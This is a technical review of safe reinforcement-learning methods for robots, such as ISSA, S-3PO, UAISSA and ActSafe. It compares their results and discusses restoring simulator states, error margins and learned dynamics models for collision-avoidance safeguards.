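PPO-ISSA had zero cost in every setting throughout training. The table gives each method's final reward as a multiple of plain PPO's. The last column gives the cost rate over all of training for whichever baseline did best, also relative to plain PPO.

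| Setting (obstacle size) | PPO-ISSA | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Learned safety layer | Lowest baseline cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 1 hazard (0.05) | 1.077 | 1.003 | 1.012 | 1.038 | 0.859 |
| Goal, 4 hazards (0.05) | 0.961 | 0.983 | 1.022 | 1.014 | 0.676 |
| Goal, 1 hazard (0.15) | 1.008 | 1.086 | 1.011 | 1.018 | 0.398 |
| Goal, 4 hazards (0.15) | 0.895 | 0.948 | 0.932 | 1.038 | 0.303 |
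| Goal, 1 pillar (0.15) | 1.056 | 0.968 | 0.976 | 1.017 | 0.239 |
| Goal, 4 pillars (0.15) | 0.965 | 1.035 | 1.060 | 1.094 | 0.159 |
| Push, 1 hazard (0.15) | 0.841 | 1.124 | 0.872 | 1.107 | 0.228 |
| Push, 4 hazards (0.15) | 0.727 | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.914 | 0.385 |

Zhao and colleagues report that PPO-ISSA earned 95% ± 9% of the safe-learning baselines' reward. Dividing PPO-ISSA's reward in the table by each baseline's reward in each setting reproduces this figure, giving 24 ratios with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 9%. The 9% is therefore the spread across tasks and baselines, not the uncertainty from random seeds. The ratios range from 75%, against PPO-Lagrangian when pushing a box past one hazard, to 109%, against the same method with one pillar.

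PPO-ISSA earned on average 94% as much reward as plain PPO. With a single small hazard, where a detour is rarely necessary, it earned 7.7% more, though with five seeds that difference could be chance. When pushing a box among four hazards, it earned 27% less. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO lost about as much reward on that task and still entered the hazards.

The learned safety layer usually kept its reward, but in five of the eight settings it had a higher cost rate than plain PPO. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its linear prediction, which is inaccurate for the simulated robot, and to its use of the cost function as an index, which can leave no safe action available. PPO-Lagrangian did worst in the easiest setting, where its final policy had 59% more cost per episode than plain PPO, probably because it learns from violations and they are rare there.

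PPO-ISSA had zero violations under favourable conditions. ISSA tested each action in the same MuJoCo simulator that then executed it, so its predictions were exact. The result shows that the index and the search work together when the model is perfect, but not whether they do when it has errors. All eight settings also involved avoiding stationary obstacles on a flat floor, although the four-obstacle settings could break the proof's assumption that only one obstacle is critical at a time.

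The comparison also favours ISSA in other ways. The baselines ran with the default settings that Ray and colleagues had tuned for Safety Gym, and Zhao and colleagues changed only the cost limit. Better tuning might have reduced the baselines' violations, although PPO-Lagrangian and CPO would still have had to learn from some violations. ISSA could also query the simulator around a hundred times for one correction, while the baselines could not query it. The training curves don't include these queries, because they count only the steps the robot actually took.

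Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a four-legged robot that has 12 actions and a state of 80 numbers, again with five seeds, in a room with one hazard. PPO-ISSA had no violations and earned the highest reward. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned much less than plain PPO, as they had in Ray and colleagues' tests with the same kind of robot. Learning to walk is already hard, and having to minimise a cost at the same time makes it harder. With ISSA, PPO only has to maximise reward.

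### When the safeguard is switched off

These results describe the policy and ISSA together, and the policy alone may be dangerous. Suppose the shortest route to a goal leads through a pillar. The policy proposes driving straight ahead, ISSA steers the robot around the pillar, and the robot reaches the goal and collects the reward. After thousands of such episodes, the policy may still propose driving into the pillar, because it has never been penalized for doing so.

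*CBF-RL* measures this effect with a simulated robot that sets its own velocity and has to cross a room full of obstacles. Its safeguard is a control barrier function. In every version, the training reward penalizes collisions. After training, each policy was tested on reaching the goal in 1,000 new rooms.

| Training method | Success with the safeguard on | Success with the safeguard off |
|---|---|---|
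| Plain reinforcement learning | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safeguard only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Safeguard and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When run without the safeguard, the policy trained with the safeguard alone did worse than a policy that had never had one. The policy trained without a safeguard had at least lost reward for crashing during training.

A penalty with two parts fixes most of this. One part grows with the amount by which the proposed action breaks the safety condition, and the other with the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. A policy trained with both the safeguard and the penalty avoids collisions during training and learns to propose safe actions. Without the safeguard, it still failed in 7.3% of the rooms, so it had learned most of the safe behaviour but had no guarantee of safety. When the robot's motion included random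 disturbances, this policy succeeded in 91.7% of the rooms without the safeguard, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

*CBF-RL* also describes tests in which a real humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs up to 0.3 m high without a safeguard. With a policy trained without the additions, the robot caught its feet on those stairs. One reason to leave out the safeguard on hardware is that it relies on noisy estimates of the robot's state.

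### S-3PO and the imaginary cost

Engineers have another reason to want a policy that can work without ISSA: a policy that depends on it needs a simulator running next to the real robot, fast enough for ISSA to finish its search within a control step. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes S-3PO (safe set guided state-wise constrained policy optimization), which uses ISSA during training and aims for a policy that no longer needs it afterwards. The longer preprint (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the proofs and full results.

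S-3PO charges the policy for what would have happened without the correction. If the policy proposes u_nominal in state x and ISSA executes u, the "imaginary" cost is

Δφ = φ(f(x, u_nominal)) − φ(f(x, u)).

If ISSA leaves the proposed action unchanged, the imaginary cost Δφ is zero. If the proposed action would have raised the index to 0.06 and the corrected action leaves it at −0.01, Δφ is 0.07. Computing Δφ needs no extra queries because ISSA has already simulated both actions during its search.

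Unlike PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, S-3PO can learn from an unsafe action that happens only in the simulator's test step and the robot never carries out.

Li and colleagues want Δφ to be zero or less at every step. Treating each step as a separate constraint would be unmanageable, so they limit the largest Δφ in an episode. To compute it, they keep the running maximum M and record only the increase at each step:

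D = max{Δφ − M, 0}.

If an episode's values of Δφ are 0, 0.03, 0, 0.07 and 0.05, the recorded increases in the maximum are 0, 0.03, 0, 0.04 and 0, which add up to the largest value, 0.07. The policy is trained to maximise the reward while keeping the expected sum of these increases at or below zero. Since Δφ is never negative when ISSA works, the policy can meet this constraint only by making no unsafe proposals.

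The update works like CPO's, with the imaginary cost in place of the ordinary one. It requires

current expected maximum + predicted change + 2Nε√(δ/2) ≤ 0.

As before, δ caps the change in policy. N is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the largest change in the future cost increases that the new policy is predicted to cause in any state when followed for one step. With their settings of N = 1,000 and δ = 0.02, the last term is 200 × ε.

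Early in training, the policy makes many unsafe proposals, and often no small change can satisfy this condition. S-3PO then makes a recovery update, as CPO does. For a set number of updates at the start, it accepts changes that reduce the reward. After that, it also requires that the predicted reward does not fall, so the policy learns to make safe proposals before it learns to perform well.

A network predicts how much the maximum will still rise. The true value can only stay level or fall during an episode, so Li and colleagues add a penalty for predictions above the previous step's true value. They tried six weights for this penalty, from 0 to 1, and larger weights lowered the cost rate.

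The pseudocode stores the executed action together with Δφ. Followed literally, it would penalize the safe correction for the unsafe proposal and teach the policy to avoid the correction. The experiments probably did something else, because the number of corrections fell sharply.

### How well S-3PO works alone

Li and colleagues tested S-3PO in nine settings, with two seeds each. In six, a point robot had to avoid one, four or eight hazards or pillars. The others used a three-link swimming robot, a four-legged robot with 8 actions ("Ant") and a two-legged robot with 10 actions ("Walker"), each with one hazard. Most runs lasted 6 million steps. After each batch of 30,000 steps, they tested the policy for 10,000 steps without the safeguard.

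The comparison includes TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older relative of PPO, both alone and with ISSA. The cost and reward columns show results from tests with the safeguard off.

| Setting | Corrections per 100 training steps, TRPO with ISSA | Corrections per 100 training steps, S-3PO | Cost per episode, TRPO | Cost per episode, TRPO trained with ISSA | Cost per episode, S-3PO | S-3PO reward relative to TRPO |
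|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 27.1 | 2.9 | 0.508 | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| Point, 4 hazards | 17.8 | 1.2 | 0.262 | 0.071 | 0 | 91% |
| Point, 8 hazards | 34.3 | 3.4 | 0.521 | 0.087 | 0.171 | 95% |
| Point, 1 pillar | 31.7 | 0.6 | 0.241 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Point, 4 pillars | 20.4 | 1.2 | 0.411 | 0.120 | 0.011 | 88% |
| Point, 8 pillars | 35.2 | 2.3 | 3.155 | 0.691 | 0.015 | 78% |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 12.4 | 3.8 | 0.384 | 0.260 | 0.031 | 96% |
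| Ant, 1 hazard | 2.8 | 0.01 | 0.356 | 0.383 | 0 | 84% |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.240 | 0.354 | 0.344 | 101% |

For the point robot, S-3PO cut the number of corrections by about 90% or more, but reduced the reward by 2% to 22%. In five of the six settings, the policy without ISSA had a cost at or close to zero, no higher than that of the policy trained with TRPO and ISSA. With eight hazards, however, the S-3PO policy had twice the cost of the policy trained with ISSA alone. On the Walker, the imaginary cost made almost no difference, and both policies trained with ISSA were worse than plain TRPO once ISSA was off.

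These results partly conflict with those in *CBF-RL*. In seven of the nine settings, a policy trained with ISSA and no penalty had a lower cost when run without ISSA than plain TRPO. In *CBF-RL*, training with the safeguard alone made the policy worse than plain training. The difference may come from which action was stored. If Li and colleagues stored the executed action for TRPO with ISSA, as in their pseudocode for S-3PO, the policy could have learned to imitate the corrections. The measures also differ, since Li and colleagues report cost per episode and *CBF-RL* reports success rate.

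Some tasks did have violations during training, either. With eight pillars, S-3PO's cost rate over the whole run was 0.0002, or roughly 1,200 steps of contact in 6 million. The rate for TRPO with ISSA was 0.0009. Having eight pillars makes it more likely that two are critical at once, a case the proof excludes. For the Walker, the cost per training episode was still 0.267 at the end, slightly more than plain TRPO's 0.240. ISSA's design rule assumes that a robot can produce any acceleration and turning rate within its limits in one step, which a walking robot may not be able to do. The clean result for the four-legged robot in Safety Gym is therefore less reassuring for legged robots in general.

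The theory is also weaker once the safeguard is off. Li and colleagues prove that the new policy stays in the safe set "in expectation", which allows individual violations. Their bound on how much reward an update can lose assumes that ISSA no longer intervenes after the first phase, but in eight of the nine settings ISSA still corrected 0.6% to 3.8% of steps at the end of training.

With four hazards, the imaginary cost gave a lower cost rate than a simpler penalty, the size of the correction. The size of a correction is a poor measure of danger, because a small steering change can prevent a crash, while a large one may only keep the robot just inside its margin.

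### Keeping the safeguard on

The alternative is to leave the safeguard on permanently. The policy's unsafe proposals then do no harm, but the safeguard may reduce reward. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect safeguard does not reduce reward in the long run. They call a safeguard perfect if it blocks an action only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe set in which a controller can keep it.

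The best safe policy never triggers the safeguard, so it earns the same reward with the safeguard on as without it. Any policy running behind the safeguard executes only safe actions, so it cannot earn more than the best safe policy. The best policy behind the safeguard therefore earns as much as the best safe policy, provided that the same safeguard stays on after training. Any learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in ordinary environments also does so behind the safeguard.

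ISSA is not perfect in this sense, because its index makes the robot slow down near obstacles earlier than it has to. This lowers the reward, and longer training cannot recover the loss.

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with five seeds. One safeguard simulated the proposed action followed by a learned backup controller, and accepted the action only if the car then stopped safely. It had no violations in either of two tasks. Another used a neural network to estimate which states are safe. Approximation errors caused some violations, though fewer than with CPO or with an unprotected algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. In a task that rewards fast driving around a circle inside walls, the car with the simulating safeguard learned faster and reached a higher final reward than the unprotected one, because without crashes more of the training was useful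 driving. In a task with a fixed goal, where the direct path was often free, this safeguard made little difference to the speed of learning.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to a harder problem in *Turning Safety into Competence*, in which two four-legged robots play a game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end line first, and it loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safeguard against an opponent that tried to force a failure. Then they trained the playing policies behind this safeguard and kept it on during matches.

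In simulation, their robot had a higher win rate than eight safe-learning methods and was the hardest to exploit, as measured by how well each method's strongest opponent did against it. It also worked in tests with a real robot against a human. Their proof extends the result of Oh and colleagues to two players, but it assumes perfect safeguards and an opponent that also restricts itself to safe moves. It therefore doesn't cover learned safeguards, which are only approximate, or reckless opponents.

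*FAITH* (2026) describes a method that trains the safeguard and the policy at the same time. The policy's reward contains no safety term, and the policy adapts to the interventions because it trains through them. The safeguard learns from stored transitions, including unsafe ones, so this method does not avoid violations during training. Keeping the unsafe transitions matters because the policy visits different states as it improves, and a safeguard trained only on recent data could forget what it learned about dangerous states.

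## Checking whether a simulator can restore an earlier state

ISSA can test dangerous actions during training because it undoes each test, which Zhao and colleagues describe as "recovering to the pre-simulated state".

In the earlier search example, where only driving values up to 1.3 were safe, seven of the ten tested values were unsafe. Without a simulator, a real robot would have to carry out every test as a movement, including the seven unsafe ones, to find a safe action. A single unsafe action may not cause a crash, since it only takes φ above its limit. But each test would also leave the robot in a new state, so the results would describe different situations, and halving the gap between a safe and an unsafe value would not locate a boundary. With steps of 0.05 s, a robot that starts 1.7 m from a pillar's centre and keeps driving towards it at 2 m/s touches the pillar on the twelfth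 test. By then it has searched only one of its ten directions.

### Which systems can go back

| System | What returns to its earlier condition | Can ISSA test actions on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with full save and load | Everything that affects the next step | Yes |
| Simulator that restores part of its state | Positions and velocities, but not all internal data | Yes, with a margin for the error |
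| Simulator with no load function, or a slow one | Nothing, or everything after a long wait | Only if engineers can duplicate the running program |
| System that includes a person or an outside service | Only the simulated part | Only with a model of the person or service |
| Physical machine | Its position, roughly | No |

Slow loading matters because one correction takes about a hundred queries. If loading a state takes one second and ISSA corrects a tenth of the 30,000 steps in a training iteration, loading alone takes three and a half days per iteration. If a simulator has no load function but runs as an ordinary program on one computer, the operating system can sometimes duplicate the running program, and ISSA can test each action in a duplicate.

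A driving simulator may include a robot car and a car that a person steers. The program can return both cars to an earlier state, but the person remembers the first attempt and may steer differently in the second. A recording of the person's driving repeats exactly, but it doesn't react to what the robot car does. Engineers therefore need a model of the person, and errors in that model limit how accurate the predictions can be.

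Returning a physical machine to an earlier state means recreating its speed as well as its position. To repeat a test at 2 m/s, the example robot would have to drive back and accelerate again over at least half a metre. Even then, its battery would be slightly emptier and its tyres slightly warmer than before.

### What a simulator has to save

MuJoCo's *Simulation* chapter, part of the official documentation, lists everything that the next step depends on and calls it the integration state:

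- the positions and velocities of all bodies and joints
- the internal state of actuators that have one, such as muscles
- past control and sensor values, if the model includes delays
- the time and the state of any plugins
- the user's inputs, such as motor commands, applied forces and the positions of bodies that the user moves directly
- the accelerations from the previous step, which the solver uses as its starting guess for the contact forces

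Two MuJoCo simulations with the same integration state produce identical next steps. MuJoCo can also copy this state into a second workspace, so ISSA can run its tests there without changing the training run.

Saving only part of a simulator's state is sometimes enough. Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, describes the state of its MuJoCo environments by positions and velocities alone. That works for motors that respond immediately. But if a test action half fills a pneumatic cylinder, restoring only positions and velocities leaves the pressure in place, so the next test starts with a force that was absent from the earlier state.

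The solver's starting guess matters much less. It must be restored for an exact repeat, but it has only a very small effect on the next state, according to MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter. Tiny differences grow quickly when bodies touch, but they have little time to grow in a one-step query. The chapter guarantees exact repeats only within one version of MuJoCo.

Part of a simulator's state is usually stored outside the physics engine. For example, a motor controller that adds up past errors keeps a running total, which the program also has to save.

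If a script moves a simulated person by setting a new position before each step, the physics engine doesn't move that body by itself. A query that runs only the physics step therefore treats the person as standing still. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the predicted distance between them after 0.05 s is 7.5 cm too large.

If the simulator includes random events such as gusts of wind, the program has to save the random number generator's current state, not just its seed, because each query draws numbers and moves the generator forward. With that state restored, ISSA tests each action against the exact gust that will follow, which a real robot couldn't know in advance. A training run without violations is therefore weak evidence that the safeguard can handle unpredictable wind.

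PhysX, the engine in NVIDIA's robot simulators, keeps some contact data from step to step and cannot save all of it. According to NVIDIA's *Omniverse™ Physics and PhysX SDK Limitations* page, a replay from a state saved during contact can therefore give different results. This affects a walking robot or one pushing a box almost all the time. NVIDIA recommends restarting the simulation from the beginning. This is impractical for ISSA because a hundred queries at step 500 of an episode would take 50,000 simulation steps for one correction.

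Even restarting a simulation reproduces a run exactly only under certain conditions. For Isaac Lab, a training framework built on PhysX, the *Reproducibility and Determinism* page guarantees identical results for rigid bodies on the same hardware and software version, but not for cloth or soft bodies. Changing simulation parameters during a run can also alter the order of calculations on the graphics processor, and the resulting rounding differences can make two runs diverge.

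### Testing the restore function

A tutorial, ubi-coro's *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, checks a restore by reading the state back and comparing it with the saved copy. This confirms that the numbers were loaded, but it cannot reveal anything missing from the saved copy. A better test repeats a step:

1. Take a state from a training run, save it and choose an action. Use the query function to predict φ after that action.
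2. Test a hundred other actions from the same state, as ISSA's search would, and restore the state after each one.
3. Restore the state once more and predict φ for the first action again.
4. Restore the state and carry out the first action with the code that moves the robot in training. Compare the resulting φ with both predictions.

The last step is needed because the two predictions could agree and both be wrong, for example if the query function leaves the walking person standing still.

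The error ε is the largest difference over many states, which should include some with contact and some with moving obstacles. With a full save in MuJoCo, ε should be exactly zero. If it isn't, something is missing from the saved state, and engineers should find it before they consider a margin.

If 300 randomly chosen states all stay within ε, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such states exceed it. But 1% of a 30,000-step iteration could still be 300 steps that exceed ε, and the policy reaches new kinds of states as it learns. Engineers can therefore keep checking during training. This takes almost no extra computation because ISSA has already predicted φ for the action it passes on, so the program only has to compare that prediction with φ after the step.

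This ε shows how well the simulator predicts its own next step. If the simulator runs beside a real robot, ε also has to cover the difference between simulator and robot, as well as errors in the measured state.

### A margin for the remaining error

If predictions of φ can be wrong by up to ε, the safeguard can require

φ(f(x, u)) ≤ max{φ(x) − η, 0} − ε.

The true φ after the step is at most ε above the prediction, so it still meets the original transition condition, and a robot that starts in the safe set stays there. Zhao and colleagues' stricter condition with σ* has the same form. In the example, σ* is close to 0.1 m, while ε may be far smaller.

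The index now has to fall further per step, so the design rule changes as well. When the robot drives straight at an obstacle at top speed, full braking has to lower φ by η₀ + ε instead of η₀:

k ≥ ((η₀ + ε)/Δt + v_max)/b,

where b is the braking limit. For the example robot, with v_max = 2 m/s, b = 4 m/s², steps of 0.05 s, η₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, this gives

k ≥ (0.02/0.05 + 2)/4 = 0.6,

compared with 0.55 without the error. At 2 m/s, φ now reaches zero 1.8 m from the pillar's centre instead of 1.7 m. Each further centimetre of error adds another 10 cm.

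Raising k can also raise ε, because an error in the predicted speed of approach is multiplied by k. Engineers should recalculate ε with the new k. If the speed error reaches 0.2 m/s, the amount full braking removes in one step, no k is large enough.

### Obstacles to the side

The larger k ensures a safe action only when the robot is heading towards the obstacle. When the robot passes a pillar at right angles, braking hardly changes φ. With k = 0.6, full braking from 2 m/s lowers φ by 0.025 × cos α if α stays constant. The condition can require a drop of 0.01 × cos α + 0.01, so braking is enough only up to α of about 48°. With k = 1 it is enough up to 84°, but no k makes it enough at 90°.

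Making ε proportional to |cos α|, as with η, doesn't work, because the simulator's errors don't vanish when the robot faces sideways.

Turning can help at high speed. If the example robot passes the pillar at 2 m/s and turns away at 2 radians per second, φ falls by about 0.12 in one step. At 0.1 m/s, the same turn lowers φ by only about 0.006, which is less than ε. The earlier proof by Zhao and colleagues about safe turns at high speed doesn't guarantee that φ falls by any particular amount.

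The margin can rule out standing still. Suppose the robot has stopped in front of a pillar with φ = −0.005. If it stays there, φ stays at −0.005, but the condition requires −0.01 or lower. A robot that cannot reverse then has no action that meets the condition, although it is safe. For stationary obstacles, engineers can add an exception that always allows a stopped robot to remain stopped.

They can look for other gaps before training by running the search from a grid of speeds and angles. A grid of 100 speeds and 360 angles takes about 46 minutes at 0.076 s per search. This can reveal states without a safe action, but it cannot rule them out between grid points.

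### Why trials on the real system are no substitute

Without a simulator that can restore an earlier state, engineers can't use the robot's driving records alone to determine whether an action it has never tried is safe.

Suppose a robot has driven for months and has never braked harder than 3 m/s². Its records are consistent with two possibilities. In the first, full braking slows the robot at 4 m/s². In the second, the wheels lock when the robot brakes harder than 3 m/s², and it slides, slowing at only 1 m/s². When the robot drives straight at a pillar at 2 m/s with k = 0.6, full braking lowers φ by 0.025 in the first case and raises it by about 0.069 in the second.

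A method that uses only the records must give the same answer for both machines. If it approves full braking, it is wrong about the second machine. If it rejects full braking, the first machine loses the action that would have kept it safe, because braking at 3 m/s² lets φ rise by 0.006. More driving of the same kind wouldn't help, because both machines would produce the same new records.

The same argument applies to any untried action, so engineers need an assumption that goes beyond the data, such as a limit on how sharply the result can change with the action. In the head-on example, φ after the step changes by about 0.031 for each m/s² of acceleration. If that is the limit and a tried action left φ 0.02 below the allowed value, then accelerations up to 0.64 m/s² away are also safe in that state. But engineers cannot confirm the limit from the records, because the machine whose wheels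 lock exceeds it.

Engineers could also test full braking in an open space, where a skid does no harm. To rely on the result near the pillar, they have to assume that the floor there has the same grip. This is a much weaker assumption than that a whole simulator is accurate, but braking in the open space cannot confirm it.

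## Working from a learned model or recorded transitions

A real robot cannot undo a test action, so ISSA can run on one only if something else predicts what each action would do. No published version of ISSA appears to work without such predictions. The closest one replaces the simulator with a model learned from samples. Other methods drop the search and learn a safe policy, or a safe region, from steps the robot has already taken. All of these methods rely on assumptions about the robot instead of a simulator that can be reset to an earlier state.

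### A simulator running beside the robot

A digital twin is a simulator that engineers keep matched to one machine. Before each search, the control program loads the robot's measured state into the twin. ISSA tests about a hundred actions there, resets the twin to that state after each one, and sends the chosen action to the robot. The next step starts from a new measurement, so the twin's errors don't build up across steps.

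The robot keeps moving during the search, so the measured state is out of date by the time the new action arrives. To correct for this, the twin can first simulate the current action up to the time the search will end. The search then starts from that predicted state.

Sensor errors are harder to correct. They shift φ just as prediction errors do, so the safeguard needs a similar margin and a larger k, but a larger k also magnifies errors in the measured speed. The table shows the effect for the example robot with a perfect twin, steps of 0.05 s, and distance errors of up to 1 cm.

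| Largest error in measured speed | Smallest k | Distance from the pillar's centre at which φ reaches zero at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0.6 | 1.8 m |
| 0.05 m/s | 0.82 | 2.2 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 1.25 | 3.1 m |
| 0.15 m/s | 2.55 | 5.7 m |

Some properties, such as the grip of the floor and the wear on the brakes, never appear in the measured state, so engineers have to estimate them from earlier driving. A digital twin that assumes a dry floor will accept braking commands that make the robot skid on a wet one. Comparing predictions with outcomes reveals errors only for the actions the robot took.

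ISSA's search also makes the twin's errors more harmful, because it returns corrected actions at the edge of the predicted safe action set. If the twin overestimates and underestimates φ equally often, about half of these actions will violate the transition condition unless the safeguard has a margin.

### A Gaussian process instead of a simulator

Digital twins are hard to build for complex environments, while samples of a machine's transitions are often easier to get. *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) therefore presents a method that learns the dynamics from samples, called the uncertainty-aware implicit safe set algorithm (UAISSA).

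A Gaussian process estimates a function from samples and gives an uncertainty with every estimate. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the results of two inputs should resemble each other. Usually the resemblance fades with the distance between the inputs. With a common kernel and one exact sample, the uncertainty at a distance r from the sample is

s = s₀ √(1 − e^(−r²/l²)),

where s₀ is the uncertainty without any samples and l is the distance over which the resemblance fades.

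Suppose a robot has braked at 3 m/s² and l is 1 m/s². The uncertainty is 10% of s₀ for braking at 3.1 m/s² and 80% for full braking at 4 m/s², so the safeguard would treat the prediction for full braking as little more than a guess. But if l is 10 m/s², the uncertainty at 4 m/s² is only 10%, and the same sample supports a confident prediction even if the wheels would lock. Engineers choose l or fit it to the data, but without data on hard braking they cannot tell whether it is right for hard braking.

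UAISSA uses the uncertainty to compute an upper bound on the index after the step:

U(x, u) = φ(μ(x, u)) + L β s(x, u).

Here μ(x, u) is the predicted next state and s(x, u) its uncertainty. L is the most that φ can change per unit of change in the state, and β sets how many times the uncertainty the bound allows for. An action passes if

U(x, u) < max{φ(x) − η, 0}.

Suppose the robot is inside the safe set, the predicted φ is −0.05, and L is 3. If β s is 0.01, U is −0.02 and the action passes. If β s is 0.02, U is 0.01 and the action fails, although the predicted φ is the same.

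The search is the same as ISSA's. The learned model accepts any state and action as input, so the program has nothing to restore.

### Samples and an index for the learned model

The stricter condition makes it harder to ensure that every state has a safe action. Zhao and colleagues choose a grid of states so that every possible state is within a distance τ of a grid state. At each grid state, they try actions until one increases the rate of change of d, the distance to the obstacle, by at least half as much as the best action does in the least favourable state. They record that action's transition and fit the Gaussian process to the transitions from all the grid states.

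An action that works at a grid state also works at nearby states if the dynamics don't change too sharply between them. The proof requires numerical limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, called Lipschitz constants.

The index has n = 1 and σ = 0, so over one step it changes by

(distance lost) − k × (gain in the rate of change of d).

For the recorded action at every grid state, this has to be a decrease of at least η, with something to spare. The rule is therefore k > 1 and

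k > (η + distance lost) / (gain − allowance),

where the allowance covers the spacing of the grid and the uncertainty of the model. In the example, full braking head-on from 2 m/s loses 0.095 m and gains 0.2 m/s. With η = 0.01 and no allowance, the second condition gives k > 0.525. If the allowance uses up half the gain, k has to be above 1.05, and φ reaches zero 2.6 m from the pillar's centre. The theorem as printed adds two of the three parts of the allowance to the gain, which would make k too small. The proof subtracts all three.

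The right spacing depends on the fitted model, which in turn depends on the spacing. The procedure therefore picks a spacing, collects the samples, fits the model and checks a condition on τ. If the check fails, it shrinks the spacing and starts again.

The proof also assumes that every state has an action that increases the rate of change of d. No machine with bounded states can meet this literally, because once it is moving away from the obstacle as fast as it can, no action increases the rate further. These states are not dangerous, so it may be possible to limit the proof to states where the machine is approaching the obstacle, but the published version covers all states.

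### What the probability refers to

The resulting theorem covers a single step. If φ is at most zero now, it is at most zero after the next step with probability 1 − δ. In the robot arm experiment below, δ is 1%. If the robot had an independent 1% chance of leaving the set at every step, its chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps would be about 0.004%.

Zhao and colleagues use a stronger error bound for the arm, one that holds for all states and actions at once with probability 99%. When it holds, the robot stays in the set at every step, however long it runs. In the remaining 1% of cases, the bound is wrong somewhere, and the robot could fail there each time it returns. The 99% figure also assumes that the kernel suits the machine.

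### A robot arm and Safety Gym

In the first test, a simulated arm with two joints and 1 m links moves at random near a wall 1 m from its base. Its state consists of two joint angles and two joint speeds of at most 0.1 radians per second. The spacing started at 0.5 and shrank by 1% at a time until it passed the check at 0.174, with 2,516 samples. For η = 0.05, the rule gave k = 2.54.

In two runs of 2,000 steps, U stayed above the true φ, and the arm met the transition condition throughout. Zhao and colleagues also tested 100 combinations of joint speeds at each point on a grid of joint angles. With k = 0.1, many of these states had no safe action, while with k = 2.54 every state had one.

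The arm moves slowly, so the test is fairly easy. The length of each run is unclear. The stated time step is 1 ms, which would make each run two seconds long. But in the paper's example sample, the joint speeds change by about 0.01 radians per second under accelerations below 1 radian per second squared, which would take 10 to 30 ms.

The second test uses Safety Gym, where the state has too many variables for a grid. Zhao and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network that approximates one, which removes the guarantee. PPO with this safeguard came close to zero violations. In one setting, it had 0.97% of plain PPO's cost rate over training and 94% of its reward. In another, it had 0.06% of the cost rate and 88% of the reward. The learned linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues had a slightly higher cost rate than plain PPO in both settings.

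### Where the samples come from

Collecting the samples for the arm requires more control over the state than ISSA does. ISSA restores only the current state, whereas this procedure places the arm in each grid state and may try several actions from there. This is easy in a simulator. On a real arm, at 10 seconds per placement, one pass over the 2,516 states would take seven hours. About 105 passes with wider spacing, each covering fewer states, come before it, so the whole procedure would take roughly one to two weeks without a break. The arm has a reach of 2 m, so some of the joint angles on the grid would probably put it through the wall, and engineers would have to take the wall down first.

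Zhao and colleagues show that their guarantee needs a sample within a limited distance of every possible state. Ordinary operating records are not enough, because they cluster around the states the machine usually visits.

For Safety Gym, they instead trained a plain PPO agent without a safeguard and kept its first million steps. This requires no control over the state, but the agent drove through hazards while it collected the data. If its cost rate was typical of plain PPO, it incurred as much cost in those million steps as it would in 100 million steps with a safeguard that lowers the rate to 1% of plain PPO's. The published cost rates leave out this phase.

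Learning the model therefore moves the safety problem to an earlier stage, when the samples are collected. The method makes sense where engineers can collect them safely, for example in an open space or with soft dummies in place of obstacles, since the arm's dynamics are the same with or without the wall.

### Exploring with a set of safe policies

UAISSA looks one step ahead, whereas *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned model to choose a policy for a whole episode. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost per episode stays within a limit under every model still plausible given the data. ActSafe first picks the safe policy that leads to the states where its predictions are most uncertain. The new data rule out some plausible models, so more policies qualify as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

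The agent has to start new episodes but doesn't have to return to an earlier state. The engineers have to supply at least one safe policy at the start, for example from a simulator or demonstrations, and the dynamics have to be smooth enough for a Gaussian process to model. Under these assumptions, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

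This limit applies to an average, so a single episode can exceed it. Setting the limit to zero does not help, because the theory assumes random disturbances that can, rarely, be arbitrarily large. Every policy then has some chance of a violation, so no policy has an expected cost of zero.

In simulations of a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without violating the safety limits. A version that ignored uncertainty violated them, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

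For robots that see through a camera, ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, uses neural networks instead of a Gaussian process. They consider it impractical to guarantee safety with an untrained network, so the agent first collected data for 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards, ActSafe still had some violations, but far fewer than the methods they compared it with.

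### How reliable is a learned model's uncertainty?

The camera version of ActSafe uses a recurrent state space model, a network that compresses a series of images into a short list of numbers and predicts how the list will change. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether the uncertainty of such models reflects their errors. They trained five additional networks to predict the next list and used the disagreement among them as the measure of uncertainty.

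The tests covered four simulated bodies, including a walker and a running cheetah, with five training runs each. From familiar and unfamiliar starting states, the model predicted 50 steps without seeing any new images. Berger and colleagues then ran the same actions in the actual simulator and compared the resulting body positions with the predicted ones.

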